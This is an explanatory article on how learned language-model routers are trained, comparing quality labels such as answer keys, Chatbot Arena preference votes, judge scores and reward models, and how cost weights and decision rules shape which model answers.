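# What learned language model routers are trained to optimize

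## What a language model router is and what its training target consists of

A language model router reads a request and picks which language model will answer it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, vary widely in price, and for many requests a cheap model does as well as an expensive one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price list for September 2026 in which the top tier costs 25 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as the bottom tier. A router can save much of that difference by using expensive models only for the requests that need them. OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, among others, offer routers.

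A language model router chooses which model answers each request. Some routers follow hand-written rules, while a learned router is a small model trained on records of how various language models handled past requests. Training adjusts the router to maximize some quantity, called its target, which determines the models it chooses. For example, a router trained on which answers people liked will favor models that people like. These are often, but not necessarily, the models that do well on exams, which a router trained on exam results would favor.

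### A forecast, not a grade

A router's pool is the set of models it can choose from. Much of the research uses a pool of two models, a strong one and a weak one that is cheaper and less capable. Escalating a request means sending it to the strong model instead of the weak one. Elbakoury and colleagues distinguish this kind of routing, which chooses between separately priced models with different capabilities, from two similar mechanisms. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token to some of its own internal sub-networks, and the caller can't see this happen. A load balancer spreads traffic over interchangeable copies of the same software.

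A router usually chooses a model before any answer exists, whereas a reward model learns to score finished answers as people would. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by this difference in timing. The router has only the request and what it learned in training about the pool of models, so its output is a forecast. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) calls such forecasts "ex-ante" and the grading of a finished answer "post-hoc". A cascade uses post-hoc grades. The weak model answers first, and the system passes the request to a stronger model only if that answer looks inadequate. Production systems often combine routing and cascading, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026).

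A reward model can still supply a router's training data. In *IPR* (2025), a reward model scores finished answers, and the router learns to predict those scores from only the request and the identity of the candidate model. Training treats all the scores as correct, including any that are wrong.

Before training a router, the builder needs a table of how well each model answered each question. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, build theirs by sending every benchmark question to each of 18 models, scoring the responses and recording what each one cost. The builder then turns the table into a training target by choosing a quality label, a cost term, and a decision rule that combines them. These choices are worth distinguishing because changing one can change which model answers, even if the other two stay the same.

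### The quality label

The strictest label comes from checking a response against an answer key, which is either a known correct answer or an expert's grading. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) assign an error of 1 if a model's answer doesn't match the key and 0 if it does. This works for yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice exams, but not for open-ended tasks such as writing a cover letter.

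For open-ended requests, builders can use preference votes, in which a person compares two answers and picks one. The website Chatbot Arena collects these votes. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.

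To get from votes to a ranking, they use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model m a single strength score ξ and sets the probability that m beats a rival m′ at

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.50, a lead of 0.08 gives about 0.52, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores count, so a win doesn't show whether the winning answer was correct, and both answers may have been wrong. Each model also has a single score for all requests, so a router that used these scores unaltered and ignored cost would send every request to the top-ranked model. A router trained on votes has to let the scores vary with the request.

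Builders who don't have enough votes use a judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. Judging tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but the judge only has to compare a response with the answer key. A judge has far more room for error when it decides which of two essays is better.

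Any of these numbers can serve as the measure of quality in a router's mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues write that quality could mean accuracy, user preference "or any other performance indicator", and their proofs hold whichever one is used.

### The cost term and the decision rule

The common rule is to choose, for a request x, the model m with the largest value of

predicted quality(x, m) − λ × predicted cost(x, m).

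The cost weight λ sets how much predicted quality the router gives up to save a unit of cost. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are right, a rule of this form yields the highest expected quality for a given average budget. When two models tie exactly, the optimal rule picks between them with fixed probabilities so that average spending meets the budget. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the same rule in terms of errors instead of quality. In their version, λ in effect reflects how tight the budget is. It is zero when money is unlimited, so the router picks the model with the fewest expected errors, whatever it costs.

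In an invented example, the strong model has a predicted quality of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of a correct answer, and costs 2 cents for the request. The weak model has a predicted quality of 0.80 and costs 0.2 cents. Their scores are 0.90 − 2λ and 0.80 − 0.2λ. The strong model's quality is 0.10 higher and it costs 1.8 cents more, so the scores are equal when λ = 0.10 / 1.8, or about 0.056. At that value, one cent is worth about 5.6 percentage points of accuracy. If the operator sets λ lower, the router picks the strong model.

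Suppose the models, prices and rule stay the same, but the label now records which answer people prefer. On requests of this kind, people might pick the strong model's answer 48% of the time and the weak model's 52%, perhaps because the weak model's answers are friendlier.

| Cost weight λ | Accuracy label: strong / weak | Router picks | Vote-share label: strong / weak | Router picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
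| 0 | 0.90 / 0.80 | strong | 0.48 / 0.52 | weak |
| 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.79 | strong | 0.42 / 0.51 | weak |
| 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.78 | weak | 0.28 / 0.50 | weak |

With vote shares as the label, the router picks the weak model at every value of the cost weight λ, even though the strong model is more likely to be right. An operator who hears complaints about wrong answers might set λ to zero to get the best quality regardless of cost, but the router will still pick the weak model because changing λ doesn't correct the label.

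Values of λ do not carry over from one paper to another. In *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026), the score is α times predicted correctness plus (1 − α) times one minus the cost, with cost rescaled to between 0 and 1. Dividing by α gives the same rule with λ = (1 − α)/α. Other rules use thresholds instead of a weighted sum. Ong and colleagues' router sends a query to the strong model whenever that model's predicted chance of winning reaches a threshold. In *IPR*, the user sets a tolerated drop in quality and the router picks the cheapest model within it. In the accuracy example, a tolerated drop of 0.15 would select the weak model and one of 0.05 the strong model.

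Like quality, the resource a router is trained to save can be defined in different ways. It can be money, waiting time or energy, and even one of these can be measured in several ways. Moslem and Kelleher describe a system whose routing changed materially depending on how delay was measured. Time per token leaves out the extra length of a long-winded model's answers, while time to the complete answer includes it. Token counts also affect the bill. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that escalating 2% of requests at a 25-fold price ratio cuts the bill by a factor of 16.9 compared with using the strong model for everything. If those 2% each use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor is 1.46.

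### Random mixing and the perfect router

Any router that chooses between a strong and a weak model will fall between them on both quality and cost, so a figure such as "most of the quality at half the price" means little by itself. Routers are usually compared with random mixing, which sends a fixed share of requests, picked at random, to the strong model. If all requests were like the one in the example, sending half of them to the strong model would give an accuracy of 0.85 at an average cost of 1.1 cents. Varying the share gives a straight line between the two models on a plot of quality against cost, and only quality above that line counts as the router's contribution.

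Random mixing between two models can be hard to beat. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a router that cannot distinguish between requests, with a weak model that is right 90% of the time and a strong one that is right 99% of the time. The router predicts 0.90 for the weak model on every request, which is exactly correct on average, but it cannot identify the requests that the weak model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, it has to send 88.9% of requests to the strong model. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, this reduces costs by a factor of only 1.12. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings and found that none outperformed random mixing between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Some fell more than 10 percentage points short.

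An oracle is an imaginary router that sees every model's graded answer before choosing. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best router trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 percentage points. On one benchmark, lucky guesses by weak models explained little of this gap, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers sampled ten answers per model and took the majority verdict. Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and pick up little about which model suits a particular request, even though the labels in the training table are specific to each request.

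### What the owner wants

Every quality label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the builder wants. Proxies tend to fail when they become targets, an observation known as Goodhart's law. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the popular wording, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, to Strathern (1997). The paper also retells the case of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

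*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists cheating, where someone games the proxy, as one of four ways this can happen. In the other three, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly from the start, strong optimization leads to cases where the match no longer holds, or the proxy and the goal share a cause but do not affect each other. The shared-cause case is probably the easiest to picture in a router. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, a reward model learns to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. A router trained on those scores would come to favor whichever model writes the most. How bad such effects become depends on the errors in the proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of over-optimization in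 which very large gaps between proxy and goal are comparatively common. A router choosing between two models has little room to exploit a flawed proxy on any single request, but it will repeat the same error on every similar request.

The label used to train a router may also differ from the one used to evaluate it. Ong and colleagues trained mainly on Chatbot Arena votes and evaluated partly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. A good result on MMLU is evidence that votes carry some information about correctness, at least for that pair of models, but it doesn't make the votes a measure of correctness.

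A router can fail to do what its owner wants even when its labels are sound. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) raised the spending limit on several routers, which then sent almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest model in the pool. An oracle that broke ties in favor of the cheaper model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests. The researchers split each model's score on a request into its average over all requests and a remainder specific to that request. In a regression router, the averages alone favored the expensive model in 98.6% of comparisons where a cheaper one was as good, while the remainders alone favored it about half the time. The owners had not asked for this bias, which came from training on quality with nothing to settle ties.

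A router can also meet an average quality target while all its errors fall on one group of users. Elbakoury and colleagues suppose a strong model that is always right and a weak model that is right on 99% of requests, where the other 1% are all one type of question about medication interactions. Sending every request to the weak model exactly meets a target of "99% of frontier quality", but everyone who asks that type of question gets a wrong answer. They propose a separate quality floor for each group of requests. The owner must then decide in advance which groups need a floor and measure quality within each.

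## Routers trained on human preference votes

A vote on Chatbot Arena records which of two answers a visitor liked better. A router trained on such votes predicts which model's answer people would prefer for a new request, and uses that prediction to choose a model. *RouteLLM* (Ong et al., 2024) trained routers this way to choose between one strong and one weak model. Its models are several generations old, but its experiments are still useful because they test vote-trained routers both on open-ended chat and on exams with an answer key.

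### From votes to a forecast

Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 Arena comparisons. They set 5,000 aside for validation and dropped prompts shorter than 16 characters, which left about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models. That is an average of roughly 32 votes for each of the some 2,000 possible pairs. A router for GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, the two models in their main tests, could have learned almost nothing from votes on that pair alone.

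RouteLLM used a program to sort the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, with the boundaries placed so that scores varied as little as possible within a tier. The top two tiers, which included GPT-4 and Mistral Medium, became the strong class. The third tier, which included Mixtral 8x7B and several versions of GPT-3.5, became the weak class. Any vote between members of the two classes then counted as a vote between "strong" and "weak". "Strong" here means popular with Arena voters, so Claude 1 was in the strong class while its successors, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, were in the weak one.

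The researchers then discarded the answers and kept only each prompt and its result, which was a win for the strong class, a win for the weak class or a tie. The router could not have used the answers in operation, but without them, a win for a correct answer is recorded the same way as a win for a friendlier or better formatted one.

Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded results most probable, which means maximizing

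sum over all records of log P_θ(result | prompt).

If the strong class won a vote and the router had given that result a probability of 0.8, the vote adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to the sum, compared with about −1.61 if the router had given it 0.2. With enough data, the sum is highest when the router's predictions match the true vote shares. If strong models win 60% of votes on requests for cover letters, the best prediction for such a request is 0.60, whatever the voters' reasons were.

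The operator accounts for cost only after training, by setting the threshold that P(strong wins | prompt) must reach for the router to send a request to the strong model. At a threshold of 0.5 the cover letter goes to the strong model, and at 0.7 it goes to the weak one.

If both models would answer a request well, voters will often call a tie, so the strong model's chance of an outright win is low. The same can happen if both models would fail, because the three possible results don't include a separate option for "both are bad". The router sends both kinds of request to the weak model. This is a sensible way to save money because the strong model would add little in either case, but a low predicted chance of a strong-model win doesn't mean that the weak model's answer will be good.

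### Four ways of making the forecast

Ong and colleagues built four routers with this target. The simplest, similarity-weighted ranking, fits a new Bradley-Terry model for every incoming prompt and gives more weight to past votes on similar prompts. It measures similarity S with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and weights each vote by 10^(1+S). A vote on a nearly identical prompt (S close to 1) therefore counts about ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one (S close to 0).

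The second router uses matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems. It learns a list of numbers for each model and combines that list with the prompt's embedding to score the model's strength on that prompt. This score replaces the model's single overall score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The other two routers are language models themselves. One is BERT, a small older model often used to classify text, and the other is Llama 3 8B, a much larger one. Both read the prompt and output the probability of each result. They can pick up subtler patterns than the first two but need more data to do so.

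### Good results on chat, poor results on exams

The main tests used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. To compare routers, Ong and colleagues measured how much of the quality gap between the two models each router recovered. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one 80, a router that scores 75 has recovered 75% of the gap. They averaged this figure over ten shares of requests sent to GPT-4. Choosing between the models at random gets about 0.50, and a router that sends the right requests to GPT-4 gets more.

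| Router | MT Bench, votes only | GSM8K, votes only | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, votes plus answer-key examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 | 0.475 | 0.473 | 0.603 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.580 | 0.475 | 0.524 | 0.597 |
| BERT | 0.391 | 0.438 | 0.502 | 0.572 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.573 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.600 |

Three of the four vote-trained routers beat random mixing on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions with answers graded by a judge. The matrix factorization router recovered half the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 by sending about 25% of requests to GPT-4, while random mixing needed 49%. The BERT router needed 78%, so it was mostly sending GPT-4 the wrong requests. Ong and colleagues attribute the weak results of their larger routers to a shortage of data.

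On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four routers did worse than random mixing, which picks a model for each question by weighted chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they stayed close to random mixing, and only the matrix factorization router was clearly better.

The researchers then added about 1,500 questions from a part of MMLU not used for testing. They labeled each one by checking both models' answers against the answer key. These examples made up less than 2% of the training data, yet they lifted all four routers well above random mixing on MMLU. To recover half the gap, the routers now needed GPT-4 for 35% to 41% of questions, compared with 50% for random mixing.

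These differences affect the savings the paper reports. Its largest figure is for MT Bench, where random mixing needs 3.66 times as many GPT-4 calls to recover half the gap as a router that was also trained on labels from a judge. On MMLU, the same ratio is 1.41 for the best router, which was trained with the answer-key examples.

### What distribution shift leaves open

Ong and colleagues attribute the poor exam results to distribution shift, meaning that the test prompts were unlike the training prompts. To measure this, they found the most similar training prompt for each test prompt and averaged the similarities. With the Arena data, the average was 0.61 for MT Bench, 0.49 for GSM8K and 0.48 for MMLU. Adding the answer-key examples raised the MMLU average to 0.57. Higher similarity generally went with better routing.

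This is plausible, but the MMLU experiment changed two things at once. The added examples resembled the test questions, and their labels recorded which model was right instead of which one people preferred. Either change could have produced the improvement. MT Bench has the same problem, since its questions are closest to the Arena prompts and its grades are closest to a voter's opinion. Votes on MMLU questions, or answer-key labels on ordinary Arena prompts, would help separate the two explanations, but Ong and colleagues tested neither.

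One of their other results does support distribution shift as the explanation. When they added about 120,000 comparisons made by a judge on general chat prompts, all four routers rose above random mixing on GSM8K. Those labels were still preferences, so at least on mathematics, more data and wider coverage helped even without labels for correct answers.

Similarity cannot explain why the routers differ from one another, though. BERT did worst on MT Bench, the benchmark most similar to its training data. Three of the four routers did worse on GSM8K than on MMLU, although GSM8K was slightly more similar to the Arena prompts. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that routers trained on the same data can differ widely on the same benchmark "without a clear explanation".

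The routers were also tested on two pairs of models that were missing from the training data: Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. Without retraining, the routers trained with the judge's labels scored between 0.66 and 0.77 on MT Bench. They can't have learned anything specific to those models, so they must have learned which requests tend to separate a stronger model from a weaker one. This is useful to an operator who replaces models often, but it is little help in choosing between two models of similar overall strength when one is better at poetry and the other at algebra.

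### A separate leaderboard for every prompt

Choosing between such models requires a router that keeps track of each model separately. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on Arena votes in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Making a separate leaderboard for each subject instead would require too many votes. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Arena prompts, so a ranking for SQL would require about a million votes in total. A ranking for a narrower kind of SQL query would require many more.

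Frick and colleagues instead train a language model to produce a leaderboard for any prompt. They replace the layer of an existing small model that predicts the next word with a layer that has one output for each candidate model. For a prompt x, the output for candidate m is a Bradley-Terry score ξ_m(x). If the scores were the same for every prompt, they would give the ordinary Arena leaderboard. As in *RouteLLM*, training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded votes, but it uses far more of them, up to 1.5 million on 130 models. The ordinary leaderboard predicted 41,507 held-out votes better than a coin flip, and the best prompt-specific version improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

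They also found a use for votes of "both are bad". One version of the method adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero and sets

P(both bad | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m(x)) + e^(ξ_m′(x))).

The chance of a "both bad" verdict is one in three if both models score 0, and about 6% if both score 2. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish two excellent models from two terrible ones. Here a high score also means that voters are likely to find the answer acceptable, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. But the verdict is still the voter's opinion, and voters won't report errors they don't notice.

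### Winning votes and climbing the leaderboard

Given these scores, a router could maximize either the share of votes it wins against a fixed mix of opponents or its own Bradley-Terry score as an entry on the leaderboard. Frick and colleagues prove that, under a cap on cost, both goals have the same solution.

Let π_m be the probability that the router picks model m for the prompt, c_m the cost of that model and C the cap. Let q_k be the share of opponents that are model k, and W_mk the probability that m beats k on this prompt. The router has to

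maximize the sum over m and k of π_m × W_mk × q_k,

subject to: the sum of π_m × c_m is at most C, the π_m add up to 1, and none of them is negative.

The objective to maximize is the router's expected win rate. Because the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities π_m, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The proof depends on how a win rate becomes a leaderboard score. Call the router's expected win rate R. The Bradley-Terry score that best fits the router's results is the number s for which

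the sum over k of q_k / (1 + e^(ξ_k(x) − s)) = R.

The left side is the win rate that a model with score s would have against the same opponents. It always rises with s, so whatever maximizes the win rate also maximizes the score.

In an invented example, the only opponent has a score of 0 on the prompt. The strong model has a score of 1.0, beats the opponent 73% of the time and costs 2 cents. The weak model has a score of 0.2, beats the opponent 55% of the time and costs 0.2 cents. With average cost capped at 1.1 cents, the router picks each model with probability 0.5 and wins about 64% of votes. That win rate corresponds to a score of 0.58, the highest that any mixture of the two models can reach under the cap.

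With a single cap, the router never needs to mix more than two models for a prompt. If the highest-scoring model costs less than the cap, the router always picks it, regardless of the opponents. As the program is written, the cap applies to each prompt separately, so money saved on an easy prompt can't be spent on a better model for a hard one. A single cost weight λ for all requests, as in the rule from Dekoninck and colleagues, does allow this.

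The theorem assumes that a Bradley-Terry model describes the votes on every prompt. This assumption fails if preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of votes. Each model has one win and one loss, so with equally many votes on each pair, the fitted scores are equal and give the router no basis for choosing among the three. But if half the opponents are A and a quarter each are B and C, choosing C wins 52.5% of votes and choosing B only 47.5%, counting a model's contests with itself as even. The best choice depends on the opponents in a way that no set of scores can express. Frick and colleagues note that any such cycle breaks the equivalence.

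Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a router which wins the most votes also ranks highest on a leaderboard built from votes. Both are measures of popularity, and the proof doesn't depend on whether the router's answers are correct.

### First place in January 2025

Between January 19 and 27, 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four sizes of their router on Chatbot Arena. Each chose among 34 models with no limit on cost, and the four collected 8,616 votes in comparisons with other models on the site. The best router ranked first with a score of 1389, 25 points ahead of Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model in its pool. If Arena scores follow the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes.

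All four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206. Larger routers generally did better, but the best one had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest had 7 billion. The only explanation Frick and colleagues offered was statistical noise. The gain was larger when they compared routers and single models by their worst category, where the best router led the best single model by 51 points. The 7-billion version sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206. So with enough votes, a router can learn how models differ by subject, although Lu and colleagues found that most routers learn little beyond overall strength.

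The researchers also tested the routers on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers, using a smaller pool of models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.3 and the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2, which is a tie on a test of this size. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had come first with voters, scored 58.4.

The routers led the best single model with voters but only tied it on LiveBench. A tie is still a fairly good result for a router that was never trained on correct answers. ChatGPT-4o, which Frick and colleagues list among the top models on the Arena at the time, scored only 49.4 on LiveBench, so a router that sent every prompt to it would have done much worse. Prompt-specific votes evidently contain a good deal of information about which models get exam-style questions right.

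### Arena's Max

On February 4, 2026, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, released Max, a router product built on more than 5 million votes. Max probably shares a method with the system in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Evan Frick, that paper's first-named author, is one of the two researchers who presented Max in Arena's *March 2026* (2026). One version of Max also competed under the codename theta-hat, the name of the symbol θ̂, which the paper uses for its fitted leaderboard function.

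Frick and a colleague, Derry Xu, argued there that routing is still useful because differences between models are finer than an overall leaderboard shows. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025, before the company changed its name) gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but 1545 and 1440 on expert-level prompts. A router that recognizes expert prompts can choose the better model each time and beat both overall.

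Theta-hat reached first place on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500 and also led in coding, mathematics and expert prompts. Most people use a different version of Max, which also takes waiting time into account and which Arena made the default in its ordinary chat mode. One such latency-aware version, codenamed arcstride, scored 1495, and its answers began more than 16 seconds sooner than those of the next-best model. The five-point difference from theta-hat is worth less than one percentage point in win rate on the Elo scale, so most users would probably accept it for a shorter wait.

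In May 2026 Max expanded to images, web search and front-end coding, and Arena published some details of how it routes requests. Max sent 62% of prompts about images to one model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Arena attributes a gain of 12 points to the remaining 38%. Overall, Max finished 3 points ahead of the best single model and responded more than 20 seconds faster. If the 12 points are measured against sending everything to gpt-5.2-chat-latest, that model alone would have been about 9 points behind the best one. Max would then be using a fast, slightly less popular model for most image prompts and making up the difference on the rest.

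The target varied by task. For text, Arena measured the time until an answer begins. For front-end coding, it measured the time until the whole answer is finished, because users see nothing before then. As a result, Max used versions of Claude Opus 4.5 more than their quality alone would suggest. For editing single images, the settings favored quality, and Max relied heavily on the top model, gpt-image-2. For editing several images at once, they favored speed, and Max was 22 seconds faster than gpt-image-2. Max came second to gpt-image-2 in both kinds of editing.

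These rankings compare Max only with the models that were available to it when Arena last trained and tested it. Arena retrains the router periodically, and a new model can outrank it between retrainings.

For Max's launch, Arena also ran it on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026) names Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, all of which have answer keys. Arena described the results as "on par with the current top models" and noted that it had not optimized Max for these tests. As with the LiveBench result a year earlier, a router led in votes but roughly tied with the best models on questions with known answers.

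### The same kind of vote trains and ranks the router

Max learned from Arena votes, and its score of 1500 also comes from Arena votes. It was not tested on its own training data, however, because Max (Theta-hat) competed in the site's battle mode, where visitors vote on new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Its score is good evidence that Arena's visitors like the answers it selects.

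A high score on a preference leaderboard is much weaker evidence that a router's answers are right than that voters prefer them, because any bias in the votes affects the training and the test in the same way. In the invented example from the previous section, where voters slightly preferred the less accurate model, a router would score higher by picking that model. More votes of the same kind would make the router more confident and its score more precise without revealing the bias.

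The influence of style on votes is more of a concern when the pool is large. A router with 34 models to choose from instead of two can pick the one whose style appeals most to voters on each type of prompt, while a single model on the leaderboard has to answer every prompt itself. Because the router gains its lead entirely by predicting votes, some of that lead could come from qualities that voters reward by mistake.

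Vote-trained routers do not seem to sacrifice much accuracy for appeal on exam-like questions, since they did not fall well behind the best single models on exams. But most questions people ask on the Arena have no answer key. The routers' lead in votes may reflect real differences in clarity and usefulness that exams don't measure, or it may partly reflect voters' preference for confident and agreeable answers, and the leaderboard score is consistent with both explanations.

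Arena's newest version of Max, released on October 12, 2026, is for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Arena reported frontier performance at 37% lower cost than the top models. This version may face a broader test on the agent leaderboard, which, according to Arena, combines measures such as how often tasks succeed and how well users can steer the agent. The leaderboard does not rank models by votes between two answers. A high rank there would be more informative about a vote-trained router than another first place in voting, provided that the router had not also been trained on those measures.

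## Routers trained on judge scores, reward models and answer keys

A program can score every model's answer to every training request without collecting preference votes from people, and can do so again whenever the pool of models changes. It may compare texts, apply a reward model, prompt a judge or check an answer key. The router learns to predict the scores from whichever method the builder picks, including the mistaken ones.

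### Text similarity in Hybrid LLM

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained one of the earliest routers between a strong and a weak language model. They graded responses with BARTScore, which uses the small language model BART to rate how closely a response matches a reference answer. Grading with BARTScore costs much less than grading with GPT-4.

For each request, the router outputs p, the predicted probability that the weak model's response scores at least as high as the strong model's. Training compares p with a label y and minimizes the cross-entropy loss

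−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over all training requests. As in *RouteLLM*, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the true frequencies, and the operator sets a threshold afterward. Requests with a p above it go to the weak model.

The simplest version compares one response from each model and sets y to 1 if the weak model did at least as well, and 0 otherwise. Because a model's responses to the same request vary, Ding and colleagues also sampled ten responses from each model and set y to the share of comparisons in which the weak model did at least as well. Both versions worked poorly when the strong model was much better than the weak one. With FLAN-T5 (800 million parameters) as the weak model and Llama 2 13B as the strong one, the share was zero for almost 90% of requests, and the routers did barely better than assigning requests at random.

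The researchers then relaxed the label to record how often the weak model came within a margin t of the strong one, and they chose the t that spread the labels as far apart as possible. When a router trained on these labels sent 40% of requests to FLAN-T5, the average BARTScore fell by 10.3% compared with using Llama 2 for everything. The drop was 13.8% with single-response labels and 13.1% with ten-response labels.

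The margin t made training easier, but it also changed what counts as good enough. It was chosen to spread the labels well, without considering how much worse an answer users would accept.

Like votes, these labels are relative, since they only compare the two models. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt this router for comparison, along with one trained on an absolute label, which was 1 only if the weak model's answer matched the known correct one. If both models usually fail on some kind of request, a router trained on the relative label may choose the weak model, which costs less, while one trained on the absolute label will escalate to the strong model, which costs more and is usually wrong too.

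Text similarity is still used to train routers. *RouteNLP* (2026) trains on BERTScore, a related measure, for tasks such as customer service replies. Its developers acknowledge that BERTScore overstates differences in quality but argue that it ranks the models correctly.

### Imitating a reward model in Zooter

A reward model can score answers without a reference text. *Routing to the Expert* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used one called QwenRM to train a router called Zooter. The researchers sent 47,986 training requests to each of six models, and QwenRM scored the answers. All six models had 13 billion parameters, so the training target left out cost.

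Training first turns the rewards r for a request into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

s_i = e^(r_i) / (sum over all models j of e^(r_j)).

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The router sees only the request and outputs its own share z_i for each model. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares,

sum over models i of z_i × log(z_i / s_i),

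which is zero when they are identical. The router therefore learns how far apart the models are as well as which one comes first.

Rewards for individual answers were noisy, so the researchers tagged each request by subject and blended its rewards with the average rewards for its tags. The best blend gave the individual rewards a weight of 0.3. Tag averages alone also worked better than individual rewards alone.

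Zooter beat the best single model in its pool on open-ended requests, scoring 0.93 to 0.91 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge. But it did much worse than WizardLM, one of the six models in the pool, on three benchmarks with checkable answers (MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval). Zooter averaged 34.2 on these, while sending every request to WizardLM would have averaged 44.2.

Most of this shortfall came from the labels. An oracle would have scored 75.3 on these benchmarks. QwenRM scored only 38.6 when it chose among the six finished answers itself, so even a router that predicted QwenRM's choices perfectly would have scored below WizardLM. Lu and colleagues conclude that reward models still had trouble judging knowledge, mathematics and code.

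### 120,000 judged comparisons for $700

*RouteLLM*, whose vote-trained routers appear in the previous section, also used a judge. Ong and colleagues started from Nectar, a public dataset that included GPT-4's answers to a wide range of requests. They generated answers to the same requests with Mixtral 8x7B and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers. This produced about 120,000 labels for around $700. Adding them to the Arena votes improved all four routers. The table uses the same measure as the previous section's table, on which random mixing scores about 0.50.

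| Router | MT Bench, votes plus judge | Gain over votes only | GSM8K, votes plus judge | Gain over votes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.759 | +0.149 | 0.568 | +0.093 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.802 | +0.222 | 0.565 | +0.090 |
| BERT | 0.751 | +0.360 | 0.531 | +0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.679 | +0.106 | 0.622 | +0.161 |

The average gain was about 0.21 on MT Bench and 0.11 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is more convincing because its answers are checked against a key. MT Bench uses a judge, normally GPT-4, so some of its gain may come from using the same judge's scores for both training and testing.

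GPT-4 was also comparing its own answers with another model's. Ong and colleagues followed published advice on reducing judge bias, but they may not have removed all of it. A constant bias toward GPT-4 would do little harm, because it would raise the predicted chance of a GPT-4 win on every request, and the operator could compensate by raising the threshold. A bias stronger on some kinds of request would be worse, because the router would send those requests to GPT-4 unnecessarily.

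### What a router inherits from its judge

A judge's score for model m on request x can be written as

label(x, m) = quality(x, m) + bias(x, m) + noise.

With enough data, the random noise in a judge's scores averages out, but its bias remains. Suppose two models cost the same and have true qualities of 0.80 and 0.77 on some kind of request, but the second writes longer answers and the judge adds 0.05 for length. The router learns to predict 0.80 and 0.82, so it always picks the worse model for these requests.

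Many judges favor whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. If the builder randomizes the order, this position bias is unrelated to the request or the model, so it mostly adds noise to the router's training data. Biases toward length, style or the judge's own answers are harder to remove because they favor particular models.

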